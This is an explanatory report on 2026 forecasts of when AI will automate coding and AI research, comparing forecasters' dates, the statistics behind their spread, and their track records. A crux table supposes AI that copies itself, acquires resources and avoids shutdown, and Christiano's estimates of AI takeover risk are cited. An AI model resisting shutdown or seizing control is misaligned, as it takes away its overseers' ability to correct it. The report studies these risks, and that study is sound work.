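In August, Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to predict when the Automated Coder will arrive. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses how much AI speeds up software engineers. A speedup of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume the part above 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of 2 in August 2026, with the part above 1 doubling every 5 months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20. The part above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date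 changes with other values that Lifland and colleagues considered as evidence.

| Speedup of engineers in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times, top of the range in a METR study | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 4 times, from an Anthropic staff survey | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 times | 3.5 months, from changes in Anthropic's surveys | November 2027 |

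METR thought its study understated the speedup, because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overstated theirs. But this uncertainty changes the date by less than two years, whereas nobody knows whether any finite task length would be enough. The group found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates.

In their August forecasts, Kokotajlo, Brendan Halstead and Lifland agreed that the Automated Coder could arrive very soon, but disagreed mostly about how long it might take if it didn't. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, and Lifland gave it the same chance by June 2027. Their medians were spread across about two years. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that it would arrive by April 2030, while Halstead had the same confidence only for January 2050 and Lifland for October 2070.

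### The forecast of November 2026

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts much more. All six authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive during 2027. They give a 35–65% chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development.

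In August, Lifland's median for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was January 2030. Less than three months later, he expected one that could replace its researchers by the end of 2027. His forecast moved by more than the two years between those dates, because replacing researchers is a harder milestone.

Neither figure is the probability that the transition itself will be fast. A Superhuman AI Researcher would still have to become good at tasks other than AI research, and TED-AI would only just have passed the best human experts. The forecasts do imply very fast progress up to TED-AI, which would have to arrive within 14 months. But someone could accept them and still expect getting from TED-AI to superintelligence to take a long time.

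The authors based the revision on several methods, most of which simply continue a recent trend.

| Method | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Continue the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Continue the rise in staff's estimates of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Continue the rise in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
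| Continue the growth in how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model, if software alone can drive an explosion | Sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match METR's findings for November | February 2027 |

The simple extrapolation of research taste is the most informative of these because it doesn't assume that progress will accelerate any further. If AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, it will match that of the best human researchers in the second half of 2027. To reject this forecast, someone would have to doubt the recent rate or the way taste is measured, because the forecast doesn't depend on the self-improvement loop growing stronger.

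The last row of the table uses the full model, with all its feedback. The authors kept only the simulated futures in which AI makes overall progress 1.7 times faster in November 2026, the figure they derive from METR's report. The median date in those futures is February 2027, earlier than any of the simple methods gives, because further automation speeds up progress and because AI in these runs already has better research taste. In the median case, its research taste matched that of a typical human researcher by September 2026.

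AI agents did so badly in Epoch AI's October test that February 2027 looks too early, even if Anthropic's unreleased models are better than the ones tested.

The filter also keeps only very unusual runs, fewer than 4% even with Kokotajlo's August inputs. If the model is sound and METR is right, those are the runs to trust. But the fact that so few runs pass is also a reason to suspect the model. The authors looked for the cause and tried changing both the model's inputs and its structure, but reached no firm conclusion.

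The dates moved later when they also required AI's effect in May 2026 to have been 1.2 times. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but most of the runs that passed the first filter were rising even faster. The result also depends on METR's central estimate. METR said a lower pace of 1.3 would not surprise it. If AI were still responsible for 80% of the acceleration at that pace, AI's contribution would be only 1.24 times.

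Several of the simple methods rely on data from Anthropic, so the methods are not independent checks on one another. If the company's recent progress turned out to be a temporary jump, several of these dates would move later together. The authors say they published quickly because of the urgency and may have made modelling errors, but they think these are very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

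### Other forecasters

Other people who study AI also published forecasts in November 2026. The table includes one from 2021 for comparison.

| Forecaster and date | Event | Deadline | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano, 2021 | World output doubles in one year without first doubling over a complete four-year period | None | About 30% | None stated |
| Dwarkesh Patel, 13 November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | 2030 | Expects it, but gives no number | None stated |
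| Nikola Jurkovic, 13 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Early 2028 | About 50% | No slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, 16 November 2026 | Superintelligence | Within a year | About one third | No slowdown |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, 18 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2027 | Somewhat under 50% | None stated |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 27 November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | Above 50% | None stated |
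| Ege Erdil, 27 November 2026 | The same | Before 2029 | About 20% | None stated |

Patel changed position the most. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year superintelligence seemed at least most of a decade away. By November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel expected AI to then progress so much in a single year that it would soon match the best experts in every field, perhaps as early as 2027.

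METR's report was part of the reason, but AI's results in mathematics mattered more. AI solved famous problems without showing much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields. This is a serious limitation for mathematicians, because they want to understand mathematics, and a single proof may not help them much. AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method trains a better model. The persistence that helped AI solve those problems could therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

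Patel had argued for a year and a half that AI's inability to learn on the job made it much less useful, and still thinks AI is worse than people at almost everything. The new forecast assumes that AI will become good enough at research to automate it before overcoming these weaknesses, and that the research will then fix them.

The obvious weakness is that mathematics has a clear standard of success, but somebody has to decide what counts as better AI. Patel (2026) takes up this objection in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. Researchers can already measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and they could test how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods that improve one such score have often worked elsewhere. The transformer's inventors built it for translation, and it turned out to be good at writing and generating images.

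A related objection is that progress depends on data, which AI can't produce just by thinking. Patel's own study found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training between 2019 and 2026 than better model designs did. But the data improved mainly because AI researchers filtered text and generated artificial examples. They do this work without being experts in other subjects, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too. This is a good reply for initial training, but not for areas where the only useful feedback comes from slow physical experiments.

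Christiano has given nearly the same probability to two very different claims. In 2021, during his debate with Yudkowsky, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff as defined by his own economic test, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten reported the forecast as "about a 1/3 chance". The 2021 forecast had no deadline and was about how the world economy would grow whenever powerful AI arrived.

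In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow down. If world output then doubled within the following year, the takeoff would count as fast on the 2021 test, because nothing close to a four-year doubling would have come first. An explosion could also come later, within the remaining two thirds. His probability of a fast takeoff has therefore probably risen well above 30%, even though the headline number has hardly changed.

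Christiano put the risk that AI takes over within the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if companies proceed without precautions that would slow them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarizes his view as a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if development goes at full speed. The 50% figure isn't limited to the next year, so it doesn't conflict with the lower ones.

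METR's report was Jurkovic's main evidence. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) cites Ryan Greenblatt's observation that AI research in *AI 2027* doesn't reach the current real-world speedup until about March 2027. Lifland and colleagues calculate that reality is five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. In August, they had estimated that events were moving only 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. But that estimate came from checking the scenario's predictions more broadly, while the new one covers only how much AI speeds up AI research, so the real world could be ahead on that measure and behind on others.

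Mowshowitz puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". If nobody slowed development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the other revisions but thinks Anthropic and OpenAI had published most of the evidence months earlier, in describing their own work. He also worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than just a possibility. His disagreement with the AI Futures Project is small, since "likely" can mean barely more than even odds. Kokotajlo later called the full automation of AI research in 2027 "slightly more likely than not".

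### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo made that remark in a discussion with Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel had planned the discussion as a debate but found that the two agreed on more than expected (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

Erdil thinks they differ mainly on whether AI could improve enormously with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data, which he describes as something like ten years of progress in six months. He thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too weak to make it likely. He puts the chance at "maybe 10–20%" over the next three years. The 20% in Patel's summary is therefore the top of his range, and his period ends almost a year after the summary's deadline.

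Kokotajlo argues that AI will probably automate AI research completely in 2027, or failing that in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will then probably accelerate a great deal, though he is less sure of this. He also argues that the faster research will soon remove AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing a large amount of data to learn. A forecaster could accept his forecast for automation and still end up near Erdil's number. For example, suppose there is a 75% chance of automation before 2029. The overall probability of an explosion is then 53% if it has a 70% chance of following in time, and 15% if that chance is 20%.

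Both men say the difference between their probabilities isn't huge, and in one sense they are right. A 20% chance means odds of one to four, and a 50% chance means even odds, so evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would move someone from 20% to 50%. Both also agree that even 20% is high enough that society needs a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonizing China if a global treaty may be necessary.

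They disagree much more about what happens without an explosion. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If he gives a 20% chance to an early explosion, and an explosion would bring full automation, only 30 of the other 80 percentage points fall before 2040. In that case, he thinks full automation will probably come after 2040 if there is no early explosion. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any game on the video game store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

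## Why are the predictions so spread out?

Forecasts can spread out because one person is unsure, or because several people are each fairly sure of different things. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts for the Automated Coder show both, but Lifland's own uncertainty was far larger than the gap between his median and anyone else's. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by one date and a 90% chance of arriving by a date 43 years later, while the three authors' medians were within about two years of each other.

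An average doesn't show whether forecasters disagree with each other or are each unsure. Suppose ten forecasters all give an intelligence explosion a 50% chance, while in another group five give it 5% and five give it 95%. Both groups average 50%. The second group might settle part of its dispute by sharing evidence or agreeing on what counts as an explosion. The first group already agrees, so it can only wait to learn more about the world.

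Experts can disagree greatly even when the question is clear. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less. AI solved one of the problems in 2026.

### A small change in r

Much of a single forecaster's uncertainty about an explosion is uncertainty about r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, and most published ranges for r include values on both sides of 1.

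The table uses the earlier growth equation to show how much depends on this. Software efficiency initially grows sixfold a year, and β is 1, so r equals λ.

| r | Pace after six months | Pace after two and a half years | Total efficiency gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.85 times the starting pace | 0.5 times | 24-fold |
| 0.9 | 0.92 times | 0.7 times | 40-fold |
| 1 | Unchanged | Unchanged | 88-fold |
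| 1.1 | 1.1 times | 1.8 times | 380-fold |
| 1.2 | 1.2 times | 9.6 times | 82,000-fold |

Ho and Whitfill's range for computer vision, 0.73 to 2.09, includes every value in the table and much higher ones. A reader of their paper could reasonably settle on 0.9 and predict that progress will fade, or settle on 1.2 and predict that it will run almost ten times faster within two and a half years.

Early measurements wouldn't help much to distinguish an r of 1.2 from an r of 0.9. After six months, the pace would be only about a third higher at 1.2, and METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic could be off by more than that.

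More data of the same kind might not fix the problem either. Chan and colleagues point out that existing estimates of r for AI research are based on how efficiently developers can train models, and nobody knows whether r is similar for running them.

### Why a single date can mislead

Suppose a forecaster thinks superhuman AI has a 40% chance of arriving through an explosion and a 60% chance of arriving gradually. On each path, the arrival date follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The explosion's curve is centred on 2028 with a standard deviation of one year, so on that path the date has about a two-thirds chance of falling within a year of 2028. The gradual path's curve is centred on 2040 with a standard deviation of six years.

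The explosion contributes nearly all of its 40 percentage points by 2032, so the other ten needed to reach the median must come from the gradual path. Ten points is a sixth of that path's 60, and a bell curve reaches a sixth of its total about 0.97 standard deviations before its centre. With a standard deviation of six years, that is 5.8 years before the centre, which puts the median at about 2034.

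The forecaster's median date for superhuman AI is 2034, but they give only a 2.5% chance that it arrives in the twelve months around that date, compared with about 16% for the twelve months around the centre of the explosion's curve. The median is too late for an explosion and rather early for the gradual path.

Most of this forecaster's uncertainty comes from not knowing which path the world is on. Statisticians measure spread by the variance, the square of the standard deviation, because it splits neatly into parts:

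- Uncertainty about timing on each path contributes 0.4 × 1² + 0.6 × 6² = 22.
- Uncertainty about the path contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 12² = 34.6, where 12 is the number of years between the two centres.

The second part makes up about 61% of the total variance, so even a perfect forecast of how long the gradual path would take would remove less than half of that total.

The median also reacts strangely when the forecaster changes the odds.

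| Chance of an explosion | Median date | Mean date |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2038 | 2038 |
| 30% | 2037 | 2036 |
| 40% | 2034 | 2035 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2034 |
| 55% | 2029 | 2033 |
| 60% | 2029 | 2033 |

Raising the probability of an intelligence explosion from 40% to 55% brings the median forward by five years and the mean by less than two. The evidence behind such a change can be modest, since it only has to be about 1.8 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't. The same evidence would move someone from 20% to about 31% and bring their median forward by less than two years.

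So a forecaster whose median jumps by years hasn't necessarily learned more than one whose median barely moves. Some of the large revisions in November 2026 may have this cause. But Lifland and colleagues also had new data and methods, and their published medians don't show how much each contributed.

Two forecasts can also have the same median but call for very different plans. The forecaster in the example gives superhuman AI a 42% chance of arriving by 2030. Someone with the same median whose forecast is a single bell curve with a standard deviation of three years gives it about 9%. A government that asked both only for their medians would think they agreed, so it would learn much more by asking for the probability by 2028, 2030 and 2040.

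### Twenty-two people who disagreed

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Months of discussion hardly changed either figure. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly considered the arguments, and others thought the experts spent too much time with people who agreed with them.

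The institute tested these explanations in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The study, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, included eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued in an online forum and joined about 35 moderated video calls, in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

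The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Much of the disagreement was about how fast the transition will be, even though the main question wasn't about speed.

| Group | Median chance of catastrophe at the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

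The two groups barely changed their estimates, and the debate explains only part of the change. Six of the worried participants lowered theirs, but three of them said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main cause of the gap between their estimates.

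Even so, such studies often do little to change people's views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so we can't tell from the size of the gap how common either view is. The study is useful for what it showed about why they disagreed.

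### What they disagreed about

Definitions explain part of the disagreement. The two groups gave almost the same chance, 88% and 90%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. But when Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the worried group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

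Differences of opinion about technology explain only part of those 405 years. Some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which doesn't fit the question well, and three of the eleven answered "never". The question also leaves unclear whether AI counts as having replaced humans if people still make the decisions but always follow its advice.

Forecasts also differ because they define AGI differently. Sarma and colleagues explain that a forecasting website needs an event that somebody can check, so its definition of AGI tends to be narrower and easier to meet than an expert survey's. This probably makes the website's dates earlier. But they also find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and have the same data often reach very different conclusions, so agreeing on definitions wouldn't end the dispute.

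Forecasters also disagree about how much to trust trend lines. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and doubted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group gave more weight to the recent speed of AI progress and thought history was a poor guide to such an unusual technology.

But they used history too. They compared advanced AI to the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. So both groups relied on a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, but they disagreed about which cases were similar, and more historical data can't settle that disagreement.

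People who trust trend lines can also disagree, because they have to choose which part of the line to extend. The length of tasks AI can complete doubled roughly every seven months at first, but has doubled about every three months since 2024. If AI needs six more doublings to reach some milestone, it would take three and a half years at the older rate and a year and a half at the newer one.

Some people doubt that the trend leads to general intelligence. Sarma and colleagues divide forecasters into those who think today's methods will be enough with more compute and small improvements, and those who think AI still needs new ideas. The first group expects AGI by the early 2030s, and the second expects it anywhere from the 2030s to after 2050.

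A stronger version of the second view holds that today's AI can't invent the new ideas either. Automating research would then produce many small improvements, but breakthroughs would still have to come from humans. Someone who believes this could accept every measurement of how much AI speeds up research and still not expect an intelligence explosion.

The two groups also disagreed about bottlenecks. Several sceptics thought that even an AI that could do 95% of mental work would leave many important tasks to people, as happened for years with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills to lag behind its mental ones. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 somebody would build powerful AI but people would not use it widely, for any reason, such as cost or a deliberate decision. The median worried participant gave a 4% chance.

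The sceptics also argued that a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, each of them unlikely. One of the worried participants replied that avoiding one requires many things to go right. This difference in framing can greatly change the final number. If an outcome needs five independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the outcome has only a 33% chance. Someone who thinks catastrophe needs five such steps would put its probability at 33%, while someone who thinks safety needs five such steps would put the probability of catastrophe at 67%.

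Predictions of an intelligence explosion can differ because forecasters frame the question differently. One forecaster lists everything that has to go right for it: AI must automate the last few tasks, experiments must not need too many chips, and ideas must not run out too quickly. Another asks how likely it is that some bottleneck will hold while millions of automated researchers try to get around it.

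Forecasters also have different access to evidence. AI companies hold the best data on how much AI helps with AI research, such as records of code changes and measures of staff productivity. According to Chan and colleagues, researchers would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers to estimate r properly. Companies also use their newest systems internally first, so they could automate a large part of their research before outsiders noticed.

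Publishing company data should bring forecasters closer together if secrecy explains most of their disagreement. METR's redacted report on Anthropic was a partial test. Several forecasters moved their dates earlier within days, which suggests they had lacked information. But three weeks later, Kokotajlo still gave an early explosion more than a 50% chance, and Erdil gave it at most 20%. The redactions could account for some of that gap, but it seems more likely that most of it comes from how the two men interpret the same facts.

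### Evidence that might change their minds

The participants in the adversarial collaboration and its organisers proposed about 250 cruxes, which are events, most of them by 2030, that might change people's minds. The organisers turned the most promising ideas into 33 questions for quick forecasts and four for longer ones. Each participant estimated how likely an event was and what chance of catastrophe they would give if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated whether learning the answer should narrow or widen the gap between a worried participant's estimate of catastrophe and a sceptic's.

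| Event | Chance given by worried participants | Chance given by sceptics | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown, by 2030 | 25% | 1% | Falls by 5.4% |
| The compute needed for the best performance in a major area of AI drops 100-fold within a month, by 2030 | 15% | 2% | Falls by 1.4% |
| The US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | Almost none |
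| The world economy grows by more than 15% in one year, by 2070 | 43% | 2% | Rises by 5.3% |
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk, by 2030 | 20% | 3% | Rises by 10.3% |

*The figures are medians, and the last column is for pairs of one worried participant and one sceptic.*

The METR question was the best at bringing people's forecasts closer together. In one typical pair, the sceptic gave catastrophe a 0.2% chance and the worried participant about 23%. If METR found these abilities, the worried participant would go up to about 30% and the sceptic would hardly move, widening the gap. If METR found nothing, the worried participant would go down to about 19%, narrowing it. Both thought METR was more likely to find nothing, so on average they expected to end up about one percentage point closer.

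The question about compute comes closest to a test for an intelligence explosion. Both groups thought such a sudden drop would probably mean that AI had found extraordinary ways to make itself more efficient, and nearly everybody would have become more worried if it happened. The question's expected effect is small partly because both groups thought such a drop was unlikely.

Answers to the growth question show how far apart the groups were on speed. World growth of 15% in a year is somewhat below the 19% that Christiano's test requires for even a slow takeoff. The lowest estimate in the worried group was 15% and the highest among the sceptics was 11.2%, so their estimates didn't overlap. But people on the same side disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten people across both groups would become more worried about catastrophe and eight would become less worried, since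 an AI that makes everybody richer might be one that people have learned to control.

The most divisive question was whether five safety researchers, including Christiano, would change their minds. If they had, the worried group would have been much less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates at all. For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people who already shared its views would change their minds. Expert opinion is unlikely to settle the dispute, because each side trusts different experts.

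These percentages look discouraging partly because the measures are strict. Suppose somebody gives catastrophe a 25% chance and would lower that to about 6% after an event that has a 20% chance of happening. Most people would call that event very important, but on a related measure that Rosenberg and colleagues use, learning whether it happens is only about 5% as informative as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. They also didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together.

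The current dispute over an explosion should be easier to settle than the one in the study. Almost nothing that happens by 2030 could disprove a forecast about 2100, but Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about events before 2029, so one of them will soon have much better reason to change his mind.

The institute also looked for better questions by interviewing people individually. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. A conditional tree is a diagram that splits into "yes" and "no" at each event, and the later probabilities depend on the earlier answers. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their own estimates of the risk.

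Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. The most informative question overall asked whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and people would fail to respond effectively, and it scored 6.3% of the maximum. A popular question about whether machines would match human intelligence scored 0.14%.

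So these superforecasters thought the milestone that people most like to forecast was almost useless for judging the danger. They cared more about whether AI had harmed people, while the experts also wanted to know how capable it was and whether developers had given it the right goals. This is weak evidence about the two professions, partly because the samples were small. All the experts in the study were also very worried and all the superforecasters fairly sceptical, so McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference came from training or existing views.

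### Are there really two branches?

The example's two bell curves have almost nothing between them, but the real range of possibilities may not have such a gap. Sarma and colleagues add a third position, in which persistent bottlenecks could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research, and they treat all such positions as points on a spectrum. They also note that the gradual and rapid views are less distinct than they sound in Davidson's model of the economy, because AI has often transformed the world before it fully reaches human level.

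Values of r just above and just below the threshold of 1 also lead to similar futures, at least at first. With the assumptions in the earlier table, after two and a half years the pace would be 96% of its starting level if r were 0.99 and 105% if r were 1.01, a difference nobody living through those years could notice. The futures differ dramatically only if r is well above or well below 1, and a forecaster who is unsure about r should give some probability to everything in between.

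An explosion could also start and then fade, like the growth spurts Cunningham and colleagues expect. That would differ from both a full explosion and the steady climb gradualists expect.

The median behaves much less strangely if the forecaster adds an intermediate path. Suppose the forecaster gives the explosion 25%, the gradual path 45%, and the other 30% to an intermediate path centred on 2032 with a standard deviation of two years. The median is then late 2032, and the chance of arrival in the twelve months around it is 7%, compared with 2.5% when there were only two paths. If the forecaster adds 15 percentage points to the explosion and takes them proportionally from the other two paths, the median moves by less than two years, whereas the same change moved it by five years with only two paths.

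Some forecasters' views are better described as two branches, and others' as a continuous range. Erdil's view has two fairly clear branches, with a 10–20% chance of an early explosion and a long wait otherwise.

In December 2025, Lifland forecast that a transition of one to three years was as likely as one of less than a year. His model had made one to three years much less likely, which looks more like a split between fast and slow transitions, but it left out the slower feedback loops through chips and the wider economy. Those loops take years to complete, so they produce transitions of intermediate length.

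Anyone with a full set of dates can check whether a forecast has two distinct peaks. Two equally likely bell curves with the same standard deviation form separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With a standard deviation of three years, curves centred on 2028 and 2040 stay separate, but curves centred on 2028 and 2032 merge into one peak, and describing them as two branches would suggest a gap that isn't in the forecast.

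Forecasting two scenarios, one fast and one gradual, makes most sense when one unknown fact decides nearly everything, such as whether software alone can keep progress accelerating. A continuous range is better when speed depends on many things that vary by degrees, including the supply of chips, the length of training runs and how long governments make companies wait. Most forecasters are unsure about both kinds of unknown, so surveys should ask for the chance that the transition takes less than a year, one to three years, three to ten years, or longer. This lets people who expect either a fast or a gradual transition give the middle intervals a low probability, while others can give them a higher one.

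## How far can these probabilities be trusted?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the things they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. If they give 50 events a 20% chance each and ten happen, they look well calibrated. If 25 happen, the forecasts should have been closer to 50%. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

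Kokotajlo gives an intelligence explosion before 2029 more than a 50% chance, and Erdil gives it at most 20%. Whether it happens will be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five and events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. Someone who started out finding a 50% forecast and a 20% forecast equally credible should be about 71% confident in the first if an explosion happens, and about 62% confident in the second if it doesn't. They could learn more from the details, such as whether progress stalled for the reasons Erdil expects.

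An observer could pick the better forecaster about 85% of the time from ten independent events of the same kind, by checking whether at least four happened. We won't observe ten intelligence explosions, so the best available check is how forecasters have done on smaller questions.

### Forecasts that have come due

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held in 2022 to forecast risks to humanity, had 172 questions for 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers are now known. Four were about how well AI would do on benchmarks and in a mathematics competition. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

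| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, but the experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four questions were independent, the results would favour the experts by a factor of about 65. They aren't independent, because the same faster-than-expected improvement in AI models settled all four, so the evidence for the experts is much weaker than that.

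The experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters forecast $4.50. It cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect fast technological progress would explain both results, so the experts' greater accuracy on these four questions may have little to do with knowing more about AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

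Individual experts and superforecasters in the tournament did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still didn't beat assuming that the trend would continue. An intelligence explosion would be a sharp break from the trend, and the tournament gives little reason to think that people can predict such breaks.

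Accuracy on these questions also was not correlated with views on long-term risk. The most accurate quarter of participants held much the same range of opinions about existential risk as the least accurate quarter.

Forecasters did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
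|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems (1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

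The benchmark forecasts were good, apart from the one for Cybench. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that an up-to-date one would have raised the forecast only to about $19 billion.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast about as accurately as those who expected them later. Predicting next year's benchmark scores very well is therefore not necessarily a reason to prefer a forecaster's date for superhuman AI.

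The institute's newer expert panel has been running only since 2025, but its record so far suggests that it, like the tournament, underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Todd, a panelist, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most others expected. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

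In spring 2026, the panel forecast the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved a problem that hard within two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

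Even people who measure AI for a living have had trouble forecasting its progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* describes a forecast from 14 January 2026 of the longest software task AI could complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The author, who now works at METR, guessed 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40. By February a new model had reached about 12 hours, and the author raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. The measurement had become very imprecise by then, with a range of 5 to 66 hours for that model.

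Moving every forecast earlier could overcorrect for these problems, because forecasters have already moved theirs earlier and the most famous fast forecast was too fast.

### Grading *AI 2027*

Three figures for how *AI 2027* compares with reality are in circulation, and they seem to conflict.

| Date | What the AI Futures Project compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Benchmarks, revenue, computing power and other numbers for 2025 | About 65% of the predicted pace |
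| July 2026 | The same kinds of numbers, with newer data | About 75% of the predicted pace |
| November 2026 | How much AI speeds up AI research | Five months ahead of the scenario |

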